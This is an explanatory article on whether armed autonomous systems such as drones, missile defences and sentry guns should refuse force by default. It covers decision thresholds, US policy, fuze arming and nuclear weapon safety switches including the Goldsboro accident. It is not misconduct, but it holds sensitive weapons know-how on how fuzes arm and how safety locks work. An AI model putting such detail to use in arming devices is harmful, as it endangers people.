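# Refusal by default in autonomous systems that can use force

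## What it means for a machine to refuse force by default

A *force action* is a machine's use of physical force to injure, kill, destroy or restrain. The machine's designer has to decide what happens when nobody has clearly allowed or forbidden such an action. Under *default-deny*, the machine refuses a force action unless a valid permission covers it. A permission is an authorization that names its limits, such as the target, area, time and weapon. Under *default-permit*, the machine carries out the action unless a rule or a person forbids it. Every armed drone, missile defence battery and sentry gun has one of these defaults, whether or not an engineer chose it.

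Suppose an operator has told an armed drone to follow a truck and plans to check the picture once more before ordering a strike. Twenty seconds before the drone would reach the truck, a jammer cuts the radio link. The drone has received no order to strike or to break off. A default-permit drone flies on and hits the truck, because nothing has forbidden it. A default-deny drone has no permission for the strike, so it leaves its warhead unarmed, turns away and flies to a recovery point. The two drones may have the same cameras and truck-recognition software, but their designers chose different responses to the absence of an order.

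Either drone can be wrong. If the truck carries a family, the first drone's use of force is a *wrongful engagement*, meaning force against someone or something that should have been left alone. If the truck carries a bomb that kills a squad of soldiers ten minutes later, the second drone's inaction is a *wrongful refusal*, meaning it withheld force that was lawful and needed.

The operator might instead approve the strike before the jamming starts, with permission that covers that truck on that stretch of road for the next five minutes and doesn't require the link to stay up. The default-deny drone may then strike too. Default-deny forbids force when permission is missing, so losing the radio link matters only if the permission depends on it.

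### Three defaults that people confuse

Arguments about autonomous weapons tend to slide between three different choices, all of which go by the name "default".

The rule default determines whether a machine may use force when no rule covers the case. This can happen even when all its equipment works. For example, a drone with a working link and camera may have no instructions about a road that filled with refugees overnight. Default-deny refuses force in such cases, and default-permit allows it.

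The failure default determines what a system does when a part fails or an input is missing, such as when a sensor dies, a link is lost, or a position fix is too old to trust. A *fail-closed* system then withholds force, while a *fail-open* system can still apply it. US Strategic Air Command bombers followed a fail-closed procedure during the Cold War. On an attack order, they flew to a point outside Soviet airspace and waited for a second, confirming order. Without it, the crews would not arm their bombs or go further. Some nuclear command schemes, called *fail-deadly*, do the reverse and lead to a launch unless regular proof arrives that no enemy strike has happened.

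A third kind of system, called *fail-operational*, keeps working after a fault, usually because a duplicate part takes over. This is why many aircraft carry several copies of the same navigation unit. One machine can combine these designs, and an armed drone probably should. Its firing circuit should be fail-closed, but its flight controls should be fail-operational, because a drone that falls on a village when a motor fails can harm people without firing.

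A system's *safe state* is the condition it enters when it refuses. For the drone above, that means the weapon is unarmed and the drone is flying back to base. Engineers have to design this state, and on many real drones they haven't. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that most unmanned systems that lose contact with their operator become "scrap that falls out of the sky" or drift off course. Such a drone does not carry out its strike, but its explosive comes down in a place nobody chose.

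So refusing force is much narrower than switching off. A missile defence battery that refuses to launch can still track the incoming object and sound the alarm. A drone that refuses to strike can keep flying, filming, and trying to restore its link. Refusal can also come in degrees. An article published by the Modern War Institute at West Point proposes that a system should lose its higher permissions at once when the evidence behind them degrades, and regain them slowly.

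The term "fail-safe" is best avoided here because it has several meanings. A fail-safe door unlocks in a fire so that people can get out, while a door that locks is called fail-secure. The Senate Armed Services Committee uses the term differently in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which would require autonomous weapons to have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That requirement is sensible, but manual control doesn't help when a drone has just lost its operator.

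The fielding default is a rule for an institution, not for a machine. It determines whether a weapon stays out of service until someone shows that it is fit, or can enter service unless someone shows that it is unfit. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons outside a few exempt classes need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense grants a waiver for urgent military need.

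A system can refuse under one of these defaults and permit under another, so describing a weapon as "safe by default" is ambiguous unless the default is named. An autonomous weapon may need six signatures before it is fielded but no further approval for each shot once a soldier has switched it on. A homing missile that does not need the senior review may still be limited to targets its operator selected. A gun turret could lock its trigger whenever the power dips (fail-closed), while its software fires on anything not on its list of protected objects (default-permit).

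### The origin in computer security

The standard argument for default-deny comes from a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, on protecting information in computers that many people share. One of its eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should refuse access unless something permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited E. Glaser with suggesting this in 1965.

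Their reason is that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to deny access, which people notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow it, which people may not notice. Suppose an administrator lists the people who may open the salary file and forgets a payroll clerk. The clerk tries the file, fails, and complains before lunch. If the administrator instead lists the people who may *not* open the file and forgets a contractor, the contractor can read every salary in the firm. Ordinary work never runs into this error, so nobody complains, and it can remain for years.

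Saltzer and Schroeder added that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and that denying permission by default is safer for those objects.

Much of this also applies to weapons. If a drone's permissions leave out a legitimate target, the drone holds fire and its operator reports the error. But if the drone works from a list of prohibited targets, the omission of ambulances can go unnoticed through months of exercises in which no ambulance appears.

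The analogy is weaker in other places, most of all in the harm a refusal can do. Refusing a clerk access to a file may waste a morning, but it rarely kills anyone. A ship whose defences refuse to fire at an incoming missile may lose its crew, and no administrator can correct the list in the seconds that remain. Saltzer and Schroeder did count unauthorized denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside the unauthorized release and the unauthorized modification of information. An enemy who jams a fail-closed drone does something much like this, since jamming can make the drone refuse to fire, though it cannot make it fire.

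The argument about noticing mistakes also applies differently to weapons. If a drone wrongly refuses to strike a truck, the mistake may go unnoticed, since the truck drives away and nobody learns what was in it. A wrongful strike leaves wreckage and often witnesses, so people may well discover the mistake, but too late to undo it. The argument still holds for gaps in the rules that the weapon has not yet encountered. Default-deny gives the designers a chance to learn of such a gap from a complaint, whereas under default-permit they may learn of it only after someone has been killed.

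A drone also has to work out from an image whether the truck in view is the one its permission covers, whereas a computer can compare a user's name with a list exactly. If the permission is valid but the drone misidentifies the truck, default-deny offers no protection.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings, not as absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look. It seems right to give refusal by default about the same weight when it is applied to weapons instead of files.

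### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

A weapon's autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person, is separate from its default and is usually described in American terms. The US Department of Defense defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets ...". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to select and attack a target. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

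The semi-autonomous category is broader than its name suggests. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target in the final phase, so long as a person keeps control over which targets it engages. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. Their crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is in front of the seeker when it switches on. If something else is there, the missile may well hit it.

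A specific target group means a particular formation of tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a broad class such as "any armored vehicle" could qualify, but the directive's glossary excludes both general classes and particular models of tank. The definition does not settle whether a swarm may pursue the members of an approved group one by one after they scatter. In the article's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. A swarm that refuses force by default would need a rule for this case before launch.

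These definitions date from January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, so the wording may have changed.

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous doesn't determine its default. An autonomous weapon can be default-deny if it fires only at targets covered by a permission that specifies a kind of target, an area and a period, and a semi-autonomous weapon can be fail-open if its seeker switches to the nearest warm object after losing the one the operator chose.

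US policy has addressed the case of the drone with the lost link. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons for unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. The drone could finish its attack on a truck the operator had chosen, but it could not look for another target.

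The 2023 text omits that clause. It requires more broadly that a weapon complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. When the link is down, it cannot get more input, so it must end the engagement. A drone still inside its limits may carry on. The glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, but it also explains that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not getting risk as low as possible by never engaging. The directive therefore falls short of a general rule of refusal. It also does not require a person in the loop for every engagement, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, set out to correct the widespread belief that it does.

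Weapons already in use differ in what they do after losing contact with their operators. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American *loitering munition* (a drone that waits in the air for a target and then dives into it), could keep chasing a selected target after the data connection failed, according to Just Security. In Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets, and the drones could correct their flight and detonate without a signal. Russia's V2U reportedly picks its own targets without an operator. The extent of its autonomy is hard to determine. CSIS states in one place that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone, with Russia the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

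The same machine can also fall into different categories depending on policy. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target.

The machines at issue include much more than drones. Missile and air defences are the oldest large examples. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, traces them to the American SAGE network of the late 1950s, which combined radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach a target, but left the operators to order the attack. Sentry guns that guard a border or a base also count, as do robot dogs with guns on their backs, a case Breaking Defense raised when the 2023 directive came out. Armed police robots count too, though the directive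 does not cover them because it binds only the Department of Defense. The directive also leaves out mines, which are perhaps the plainest default-permit weapon, because a simple pressure mine, once armed, goes off under whoever steps on it.

Software may belong on the list too. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include programs that fuse sensor reports, choose targets and assign drones to them. This affects where in the system the refusal has to happen. If such a program picks the truck and the drone treats its message as an operator's, the drone's own default-deny check will pass even though no person chose the target.

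## Why unequal errors can favour refusal

A machine that can fire will sometimes be wrong about its target, and its designer can influence which kind of mistake it makes more often. If a wrongful engagement does much more harm than a wrongful refusal, it makes sense to accept many refusals to avoid one wrongful engagement. Decision theory provides a way to calculate how many. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the rule for classifiers whose errors have different costs, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. An option's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

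### The threshold for firing

Let p be the probability that the law allows an attack on the target in view. Let W be the cost of a wrongful engagement and M the cost of a wrongful refusal, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. A machine that fires is wrong with probability 1 − p, so firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. A machine that holds fire is wrong with probability p, so holding has an expected cost of pM. Firing is cheaper when (1 − p)W is less than pM, which rearranges to

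p > W / (W + M).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Suppose a commander judges that hitting a truck with a family inside is 19 times as bad as letting a legitimate target drive off. The threshold is then 19/20, or 0.95. If the drone's estimate of p is 0.9, the expected loss is 1.9 from firing and 0.9 from holding, counting a missed target as 1. The drone should therefore hold fire even though the truck is very probably a lawful target.

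The same formula can also favour firing. Suppose a ship's radar picks up an object approaching fast. A wrongful refusal might lead to the deaths of the crew, while a wrongful shot would most likely destroy somebody's unmanned aircraft. If the refusal is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05, and the ship should fire at some objects that are probably harmless. The formula favours refusal only where W is much larger than M.

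Doctors reason in a similar way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a paper on how clinicians weigh harm and benefit, gives the example of malaria. Doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

Even correct decisions can have downsides, since a lawful strike uses up a missile and may injure people nearby. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives a more general formula that uses only the differences in harm between outcomes. W becomes the extra harm of firing rather than holding when the target is unlawful, and M becomes the extra harm of holding rather than firing when the target is lawful. If a strike on a lawful target would also hurt bystanders, M is smaller and the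 machine needs a higher p to fire.

### When to ask a person

The machine may also be able to ask somebody. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when a classifier should decline to classify. Chow's rule assigned one penalty to all errors and another to all rejections, and later work extended it to errors with unequal penalties.

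Let a be the loss from asking. Asking has a lower expected loss than refusing when a is less than pM, which means p is above a/M. It has a lower expected loss than firing when a is less than (1 − p)W, which means p is below 1 − a/W. With W = 19, M = 1 and a = 0.2, the machine should refuse below p = 0.2, fire above about 0.99, and ask in between. So the drone that put p at 0.9 should ask if it can, and hold fire while it waits. If wrongly refusing is the worse error (W = 1, M = 20) and a is still 0.2, the machine should refuse below 0.01, fire above 0.8, and ask in between.

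Asking is worthwhile only if a is less than WM/(W + M), which is Hu's condition for a rejection option to make sense. In both examples that limit is about 0.95. Above it, the range for asking disappears and the machine uses a single threshold again.

Other fields use the same scheme. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), on language models that can hand a task to a person, proves the same upper limit of 1 − a/W. In medicine, according to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer proposed that a doctor should order a test when the probability of disease exceeds one threshold and treat without testing when it exceeds a higher one.

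The penalty for asking the operator is hard to estimate because it has to include the operator's time, the harm caused by delay, and the chance that the operator answers wrongly. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses a similar calculation to decide when a robot should defer, but assumes a fixed penalty and leaves out the possibility that the fallback fails. That is a large omission for a weapon. If the object will hit the ship in eight seconds and the operator needs fifteen to answer, asking has the same effect as refusing.

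The person may also contribute little to the decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modelled how much a human contributes to the actions of a human-machine system, using autonomous weapons as their main example. They found that the contribution is often low even when the human performs major functions. An operator who sees only the machine's label for a truck has little basis for disputing that label.

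A designer could let either the operator or the machine stop an attack. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the outcomes for a weapon with an added AI check of this kind. An attack on a protected target goes ahead only if both fail to recognise the target, but an attack on a lawful target stops if either mistakes it for a protected one. Suppose the operator and the machine each miss one protected target in ten and mistake one lawful target in ten for a protected one, and their errors are unrelated. Then 1 in 100 attacks on protected targets would go ahead, and 19 in 100 attacks on lawful targets would be stopped. Adding the check is worthwhile if a wrongful attack does 19 times as much harm as a wrongly stopped one, but it can be a terrible choice if a wrongly stopped attack does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful one.

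### When most tracks are friendly

People tend to overestimate p when real targets are rare. Suppose a radar is tracking 1,000 moving objects, and 10 of them are hostile and lawful to attack. The detector flags 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. On average it flags 9.5 hostile objects and 19.8 harmless ones, so a flagged object has only about a 32% chance of being hostile.

With W = 19 and M = 1, firing at every flagged track would result in a loss of about 376 units from wrongful engagements. Holding fire on all of them would result in a loss of 9.5. Asking the operator about each one, at 0.2 units per query, would reduce the loss to just under 6, so the flag is a reason to call the operator. On the ship, where the threshold is about 0.05, the same flag would be reason enough to fire.

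The flag alone would raise p to 0.95 only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about 0.05% of the harmless tracks, or one in 2,000, which is one-fortieth of the earlier rate. Catching more of the hostile tracks would hardly help, since even a detector that caught all ten would raise p only to about 0.34.

In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, Ralston (1999) worked through a fuller case at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research organisation. The example system has four imaginary sources of identification: a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a radar technique that recognises aircraft, a visual check, and a shared data network. Together they can give 54 combinations of readings. For each combination, Ralston calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often hostile aircraft produce it as friendly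 aircraft do.

The policy that minimises expected harm is to declare an aircraft hostile only if this ratio exceeds the odds that it is friendly multiplied by how many times worse it is to declare a friendly aircraft hostile than to miss a hostile one. With nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, and the first error assumed to be nine times as harmful as the second, the ratio has to exceed 81. It does so for only two of the 54 combinations, and in both the aircraft fails to answer the query and the radar and visual check both indicate an enemy. The system therefore declares hostile about 13% of hostile aircraft and 0.06% of friendly ones. It labels most of the other hostile aircraft "unknown-assume enemy", which would not generally lead to an attack.

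If 99% of the aircraft are friendly, the ratio has to exceed 891. The strongest evidence the four sources can produce has a ratio of 270, so no combination reaches that threshold, and never engaging has the lowest expected loss. But when Ralston assumed equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, and treated mistaking an enemy for a friend as being as bad as the reverse, many more combinations justified a hostile declaration.

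The imbalance can be even greater in real wars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed how American Patriot missile batteries performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Since some 60 batteries could each observe many of these flights, even very rare errors could lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft. Patriots fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. If each flight counts as one track, a detector that catches 95% of missiles must wrongly flag no more than about one friendly flight in 80,000 to keep p at 0.95 or above.

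### Why a default is more than a threshold

The formula needs a value for p, which the machine may not have if its camera is covered in mud or the scene is unlike anything in its training. Even with a working camera, a classifier's probability estimate may be unreliable. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

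This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the machine only has to know which side of the threshold p is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, it doesn't matter whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A drone that knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.8 can still rule out firing when the threshold is 0.95. If the range includes the threshold, the drone can't tell which side p is on. *Act or Escalate?* also proves that misjudging p by a fixed amount raises the expected loss, and that larger misjudgements raise it more. Suppose the true p is 0.94 but the machine estimates it at 0.99. With W = 19 and a = 0.2, the machine fires, and the expected loss is 1.14, compared with 0.2 for asking.

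A machine with no other information can still use the base rate as its value for p. If one track in a hundred is hostile, it should take p to be 0.01. That is below both the drone's threshold and the ship's, so even the ship should hold fire when its sensors provide no information. If one track in ten were hostile, the ship should fire. But the base rate is somebody's estimate, perhaps from last week, and it can be badly wrong on a road that filled with refugees overnight. The machine therefore still needs a default for when nobody has a figure worth trusting.

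Default-deny also takes into account whether the machine has authority to fire, which p doesn't measure. A drone may be 99.9% sure that it has found an enemy tank and still have no permission to attack it, perhaps because the commander has agreed to a ceasefire or wants to follow the tank to its base. Default-deny would stop the drone from firing in these cases, whereas a threshold alone would not.

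### Irreversibility

A drone that holds fire can often look again a minute later, but if it fires and kills people, their deaths can't be reversed. This is probably the most intuitive argument for refusal. The chance to look again lowers M, the average harm from a wrongful refusal. Suppose a commander thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad if neither could be corrected, so the threshold for firing is 0.5. If the drone can still strike nine out of ten of the targets it wrongly spares, with no further loss, M falls to a tenth of its original value and the threshold rises to about 0.91.

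This argument is easy to count twice. Someone who has already set M low because the drone can come back for the truck can't also cite irreversibility as a reason to refuse.

Refusal can also be irreversible, since a soldier may die because a machine did not fire on an attacker. The Defense Science Board (1996), in an earlier report on how forces tell friend from enemy, sketched how casualties change as a commander loosens the rules for firing. A force that never fires kills none of its own people but suffers heavy losses to the enemy, while a force that fires at everything kills many of its own. Total casualties are lowest somewhere in between, so the rule that minimises friendly fire usually doesn't minimise deaths.

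The argument also depends on when the decision becomes final, which may be well before the weapon strikes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) discusses the Harpy, a loitering munition that can search a wide area for enemy radars for over two and a half hours. Its operators may be unable to recall it after launch. If so, any refusal from then on has to happen on board.

### Incomplete lists of prohibitions

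As with the salary file, a gap in a list of prohibitions lets the weapon act. Such gaps are hard to avoid because designers have to foresee everything the weapon might encounter but should not attack, whereas a permission only has to describe what the commander wants to attack.

Designers miss things that look obvious afterwards. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighters lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew the date line existed, but testing had not revealed what crossing it would do to the software. This problem is likely to grow as autonomous systems operate in more varied settings. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent change in military AI is its spread into a wider range of operations than earlier, more bounded autonomous systems covered.

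Permissions can have gaps too. If a commander forgets to include a rocket launcher in the list of permitted targets, it may go on to kill people. So incomplete rules favour refusal by default only if a missing prohibition is likely to do more harm than a missing permission. That seems plausible for a drone over a town but less so for a ship under attack.

Default-deny protects against an incomplete list only to the extent that its permissions are narrow. If the commander allows attacks on "any vehicle on this road tonight", somebody still has to remember to exclude ambulances.

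### One flaw across a fleet

Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers will all make exactly the same mistake. Identical weapons can, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore argues that militaries should consider the total damage that every weapon of a type could do at once, and sees human approval of each engagement as a safeguard against such damage.

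Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly engaging a target on any given day. If their errors are independent, the fleet makes about one error a day and almost never makes ten. If a single shared flaw causes all the errors, nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the other day all 1,000 drones attack the wrong targets. The average number of errors is the same in both cases. The shared flaw is therefore worse only if a thousand wrongful engagements in one day are more than a thousand times as bad as one. That might be true if they started a war or destroyed the army's own front line.

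Default-deny can limit such a disaster. If each drone has permission for one target on one stretch of road, a flaw that makes every truck look like a tank can't send them across the whole country. But the drones may also share a flaw in the software that checks permissions, and then they may all refuse at once. The F-22 failure is closer to this case, because the planes' computers shut down. An enemy who found a way to trigger the flaw could disarm the fleet just before an attack. The argument therefore supports narrow permissions and differences between the machines more clearly than it supports refusal.

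### Who decides what the errors cost

All of this depends on W and M, which no instrument can measure. Ralston expected the costs to depend heavily on commanders' subjective judgments about factors such as the enemy's payload, the vulnerability of its likely targets, and the political cost of shooting down friendly aircraft. People will also disagree about how to weigh a foreign civilian's life against that of one of their own soldiers, and whether killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. The law has rules for cases of doubt, and a commander can't set them aside by choosing a convenient ratio.

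These disagreements can change the decision. A commander who thinks a wrongful engagement is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal gets a threshold of about 0.83, while one who thinks it is 50 times as bad gets about 0.98. If p is 0.9, the first should fire and the second should not. In general, the two choices are equally bad in expectation when W/M equals p/(1 − p), which is 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99.

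One sensible response is to show how the results change with the cost ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for the decision whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal order of allocation. It applies the same threshold formula with seven cost ratios, which move the threshold from about 0.91 down to 0.1. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* tries cost ratios from 0.5 to 20 and leaves the choice to whoever deploys the robot. A weapon's designers could give commanders a similar table before a mission, so that somebody at least chooses the ratio deliberately instead of using whatever number an engineer left in the code.

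### Whether good data could replace the default

A critic of default-deny might accept a high threshold but reject the rest of the policy. The critic would require a p of 0.95, buy better sensors, and let the machine fire whenever it meets that threshold. This position has a lot of merit. The Defense Science Board's 1996 report argues that better identification lets a commander loosen the rules for firing and suffer fewer casualties overall.

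Ralston's example shows how large the gain can be. It adds three sources of evidence to the original four: whether an aircraft follows the agreed flight rules, where it came from, and whether it has done anything hostile. With thresholds set so that the system correctly identifies half the hostile aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft it wrongly declares hostile falls from about 1% to 0.2%. When 99% of aircraft are friendly, engaging requires a likelihood ratio of 891, which no combination of the first four sources could reach. If all seven sources indicate an enemy, the ratio is 7,200, so the machine should now sometimes engage.

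These figures assume that the sources err independently and that someone has measured how well each one performs. Ralston called estimating performance accurately the most critical step and probably the hardest. Where accurate estimates exist, the critic is largely right, and most of the protection against wrongful engagements comes from the threshold.

But better sensors don't show whether the machine's commander has authorised the attack, and they will sometimes fail. If they cut the share of cases without a usable p from one in ten to one in a hundred, a default-deny machine will refuse for that reason a tenth as often. The investment the critic recommends would therefore also greatly reduce the drawbacks of refusal by default.

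## Hardware that cannot fire until several conditions are met

Even when a drone's software correctly holds fire, a loose wire can set off the warhead and kill someone. Munitions engineers faced this problem long before weapons had software. They designed the hardware so that the explosive cannot go off until several physical events have happened, and they chose events that rarely happen together outside a real attack.

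### How a fuze stays safe

A fuze sets off a munition's explosive. It has to work once, on arrival, and do nothing during years of storage and transport. According to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing (Redington, 2024), fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. Fuzes of the Second World War were the first to require two independent "environments", meaning physical conditions such as acceleration or spin, before arming.

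An artillery shell's main charge is hard to set off, so the fuze uses a chain of explosives called the *explosive train*. A tiny, very sensitive charge in the detonator sets off a stronger, less sensitive one, which sets off the main charge. In storage, a small rotor holds the detonator so that it faces solid metal instead of the next charge. If a fire or a fall sets off the detonator, the metal stops the explosion. Two separate locks hold the rotor in that position.

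When the gun fires, the acceleration drives a pin backwards against its spring and opens the first lock. The grooves in the barrel spin the shell, and the spin throws the second lock outwards. The rotor can now turn, but a clockwork mechanism slows it. By the time the detonator lines up with the next charge, the shell has passed its *safe separation distance*, beyond which its explosion no longer endangers the gun crew. The fuze is now armed and will go off when it hits something.

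The energy that arms the shell comes from the gun, so a shell in a crate contains nothing that could arm it. Arming requires both a jolt and spin, so the shell stays unarmed if someone drops the crate, which only jolts it, or if it rolls down a slope, which only spins it.

The American standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316, and the current version is the US military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), with a notice added in 2023. The standard requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different environments, and at least one must respond to something that happens only once the launch has begun. No single failure may be able to arm the fuze before the arming sequence starts. Redington gives the highest failure rates the standard accepts for launched munitions:

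| Phase | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

An army with five million shells in storage could meet this standard and still expect up to five of them to arm or explode before anyone meant to fire them. The figures also depend on what engineers assume about each part. Redington's sources for those assumptions include handbooks, old documents and "conservative engineering judgment".

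The method works best when the launch involves strong acceleration or fast spin. A quadcopter that lifts a grenade off the ground handles it about as gently as a soldier carrying it in a bag, so the fuze has neither to respond to. Designers have to use weaker signs of a real launch, such as sustained airspeed, which are generally easier to produce by accident.

### Always and never

Nuclear engineers call their version of this problem the always/never rule. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* says a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. The two demands conflict because every added safety switch is another part that can break and turn the weapon into a dud. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the US Army made this objection in the late 1950s, when Sandia, the laboratory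 that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, wanted to add switches that would sense a missile's flight. Sandia called the switches "goofproofers", and Air Force officers objected that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a Sandia history cited by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

Early American bombs met the "never" half of the rule almost perfectly, because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the core inside so the weapons would be ready sooner. From then on, only switches kept stray electricity from causing a nuclear explosion.

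In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set numerical safety limits for nuclear weapons that are still essentially in force. In normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million. This second limit applies once an accident has happened, so making crashes rarer does not help meet it. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

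There had been too few accidents to check these limits statistically, so Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components instead. They found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that impacts could force switches closed. Their new design began with a barrier that keeps electricity away from the parts needed for detonation. A switch in the barrier, called a *strong link*, lets the arming signal through only after receiving a specific, complicated pattern of pulses. A lightning strike can supply plenty of power but is extremely unlikely to supply the pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. Modern weapons have two strong links. The weapon doesn't store the pattern for the first, so a person has to enter it. The second responds to the expected flight path.

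A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier. The designers therefore added a *weak link*, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate but that fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, so a fire disables the weapon before it breaches the barrier. Adoption was slow, and by 1990 only half the American stockpile had the new design.

A *permissive action link* blocks arming or launch until someone enters a code. It is meant to stop people who have the weapon but no authority to use it. American engineers developed it for weapons stationed overseas, and first called it a "prescribed permission link". Of the hardware locks, it is the most similar to the software permission that a drone might carry. It does not replace a strong link, because a code lock does not by itself keep current from a burning wire from reaching the detonator. A strong link would not stop a rogue crew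 that had its pattern, so it does not replace the code lock either.

### How close Goldsboro came

On 24 January 1961, before strong links existed, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew members died, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell to the ground. Neither produced a nuclear explosion, but people still argue about how close one came, partly because they mix up the two bombs.

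The first bomb, weapon 1, went through almost the whole sequence of a real attack. The twisting fuselage pulled out pins that the crew would normally have pulled from the cockpit. The bomb's fall started its internal generator, its pressure switches closed, its parachute opened, its timer ran to the end and its batteries fired. When it hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal. A Sandia engineer who went to the site recorded the state of each part in Bickelman (1961), *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, and concluded that the low-voltage arm/safe switch, which was still set to "safe", had prevented a detonation.

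Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a film that Sandia made for its own staff. According to the film, some people could say of the accident that the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that every switch but one had operated. It also reports that this kind of switch had operated by mistake in about 30 other incidents.

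Maggelet (2013), who co-wrote a book on nuclear weapons accidents, calls the story "unfounded hysteria". Maggelet argues that turning the arm/safe switch required electrical power from the aircraft and deliberate action by two crew members. The bomb's own batteries could not turn it, and two more safety switches protected the firing circuit.

Bickelman's findings only partly support this. A second switch, in the high-voltage circuit, was at "safe", but the contacts of the third switch on Maggelet's list, which responded to the bomb's trajectory, had closed. Maggelet also accepts that faults such as shorted cables and crew mistakes moved arming switches in about three dozen incidents, but points out that none of these charged a bomb's firing system. That is less reassuring for weapon 1, because its batteries had already fired. Jones thought it credible that an aircraft breaking up could send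 current down the arming wire.

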